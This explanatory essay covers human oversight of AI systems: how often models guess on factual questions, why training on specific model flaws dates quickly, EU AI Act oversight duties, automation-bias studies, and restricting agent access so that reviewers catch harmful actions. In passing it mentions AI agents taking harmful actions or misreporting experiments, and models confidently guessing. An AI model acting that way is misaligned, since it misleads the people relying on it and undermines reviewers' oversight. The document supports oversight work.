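To teach people where an AI system fails, someone has to find the failures, write the lesson and deliver it before the system changes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question, a well-known weakness. The October figures below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

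| Model | Published | Guesses when it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

The general lesson that "AI makes things up" is much more accurate for the models at the bottom of this table than for those at the top. Someone who learned to expect "I don't know" answers from Gemini 4 Argon would be badly prepared for GPT-6.2 Astra.

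Upgrades from the same company can also mislead people. Gemini 4 Carbon appeared a month after Argon and answered 58% of the questions correctly, up from Argon's 48%. But out of 1,000 questions, Argon would give about 21 wrong answers and Carbon about 46, because Carbon guesses more often. The chance that any given answer is wrong rises from about 4% to 7%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored higher overall than GPT-6 Astra while guessing more.

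GPT-6.2 Sol is a more relevant example for programmers. It scored two points higher than its predecessor on the firm's overall index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about code, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. A reviewer told only that the new version was better would check its answers about code less carefully, even though those answers needed more checking.

Even the measurements go out of date. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model's guessing rate at 15%. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy or public and adding new ones, and the same model's rate is now 4%. A training slide with the September figure would have been wrong within a month although the model was the same. (OpenAI, meanwhile, replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days.)

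These rates come from factual quizzes, so they don't measure how often an agent will take a harmful action or misreport an experiment. But they show how quickly a specific lesson can become outdated. Annual courses are too slow to keep up with such changes. A short notice with each update, based on tests of the new version on the organisation's own work, might be fast enough.

General lessons about people and procedures stay useful longer than specific ones, which go out of date. For example, operators can learn that people feel reassured when an output isn't flagged, that a good explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and that a research claim should come with a full list of the runs behind it. But these general lessons have the weakest evidence of changing what people do, and specific lessons worked better in the experiments.

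### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on both teaching and design. In its original wording, Article 4 requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy". These measures should consider what staff already know and where they will use the system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who can get credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias (which the article mentions by name), interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people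 with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed softening Article 4. Companies would no longer have to ensure AI literacy, and the Commission and member states would encourage it instead. The Commission also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Anyone who has to comply should check the latest consolidated text, because its wording and dates may differ from the 2024 version.

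Several parts of the 2024 text fit the experimental evidence. People overseeing a system need the power to overrule and stop it, because otherwise they can't act on what they know. The "support" they receive could include time, which the code reviewers lacked. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This resembles Berger and colleagues' proposal to keep opinions separate, although here both people start from the machine's match.

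Less evidence supports the Act's duty concerning automation bias. Skitka's lesson on automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the automation didn't flag). The Act doesn't specify how many errors overseers must find, so a company could satisfy an inspector with slides and attendance lists without changing what its overseers catch.

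Article 14 also leaves out much of the work discussed here. An agent that writes a company's internal software would not normally count as high-risk, so only the general literacy rule would cover its reviewers.

### Training first, or design first?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, make a good case that training is a necessary foundation. They identify users' misunderstanding of what a system can do as a significant cause of harm, and they want qualification standards for users. They report that drivers who learn about assisted driving only by using it can start misusing it after a few trips. No one tests these drivers, even when a software update changes what the car does.

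How well a design works also depends on training. The most successful display in the Google DeepMind study showed people raw evidence and let them decide, which works only if they can judge evidence. A stop button likewise helps little if the operator doesn't know what normal operation looks like.

But the same authors also give evidence that knowledge is not enough. Shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the company's president, Jon McNeill, tested the system and became so comfortable that he missed exits while busy with emails and calls. He added that this was not a recommended use, and he was presumably better informed about the system than almost any other driver. Kahn and colleagues conclude from aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

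Design changes can also fail. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended the driver-assistance feature for drivers who repeatedly stopped paying attention. Users could opt out of some of the safety features, and regulators opened a new investigation four months later. Kahn and colleagues also describe a case in which a bias against automation caused harm involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, so a design or doctrine that favours human judgement is not necessarily safe.

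The two sides disagree less about whether to train people than about how much an organisation may leave to them after training. On the second question, the example with 1,000 actions supports relying on better system design. Suppose the company restricts the agent's access so that 800 of the harmless actions cannot do any damage and need no review. The untrained reviewer now checks 200 actions, still finds one of the two harmful ones, and raises about ten false alarms instead of 50. The reviewer also has five times as long for each action. No course in the experiments came close to cutting false alarms by four-fifths without reducing detections.

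Restricting an agent's access in this way also limits what it can do, and a company that misjudges which actions are safe will leave harmful ones unreviewed. He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide openly and in advance which code changes may go through without human review, set targets for how many changes are reviewed and how thoroughly, and keep track of the code that people no longer look at.

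Teaching people about AI limitations then serves a narrower purpose, helping them handle the cases that still reach them. Reviewers of AI agents could practice on staged failures of the current version, including failures that trigger no alarm, and get feedback. No study described here has randomly assigned people who oversee AI agents to such practice and measured both the harmful actions they caught and the good ones they blocked.
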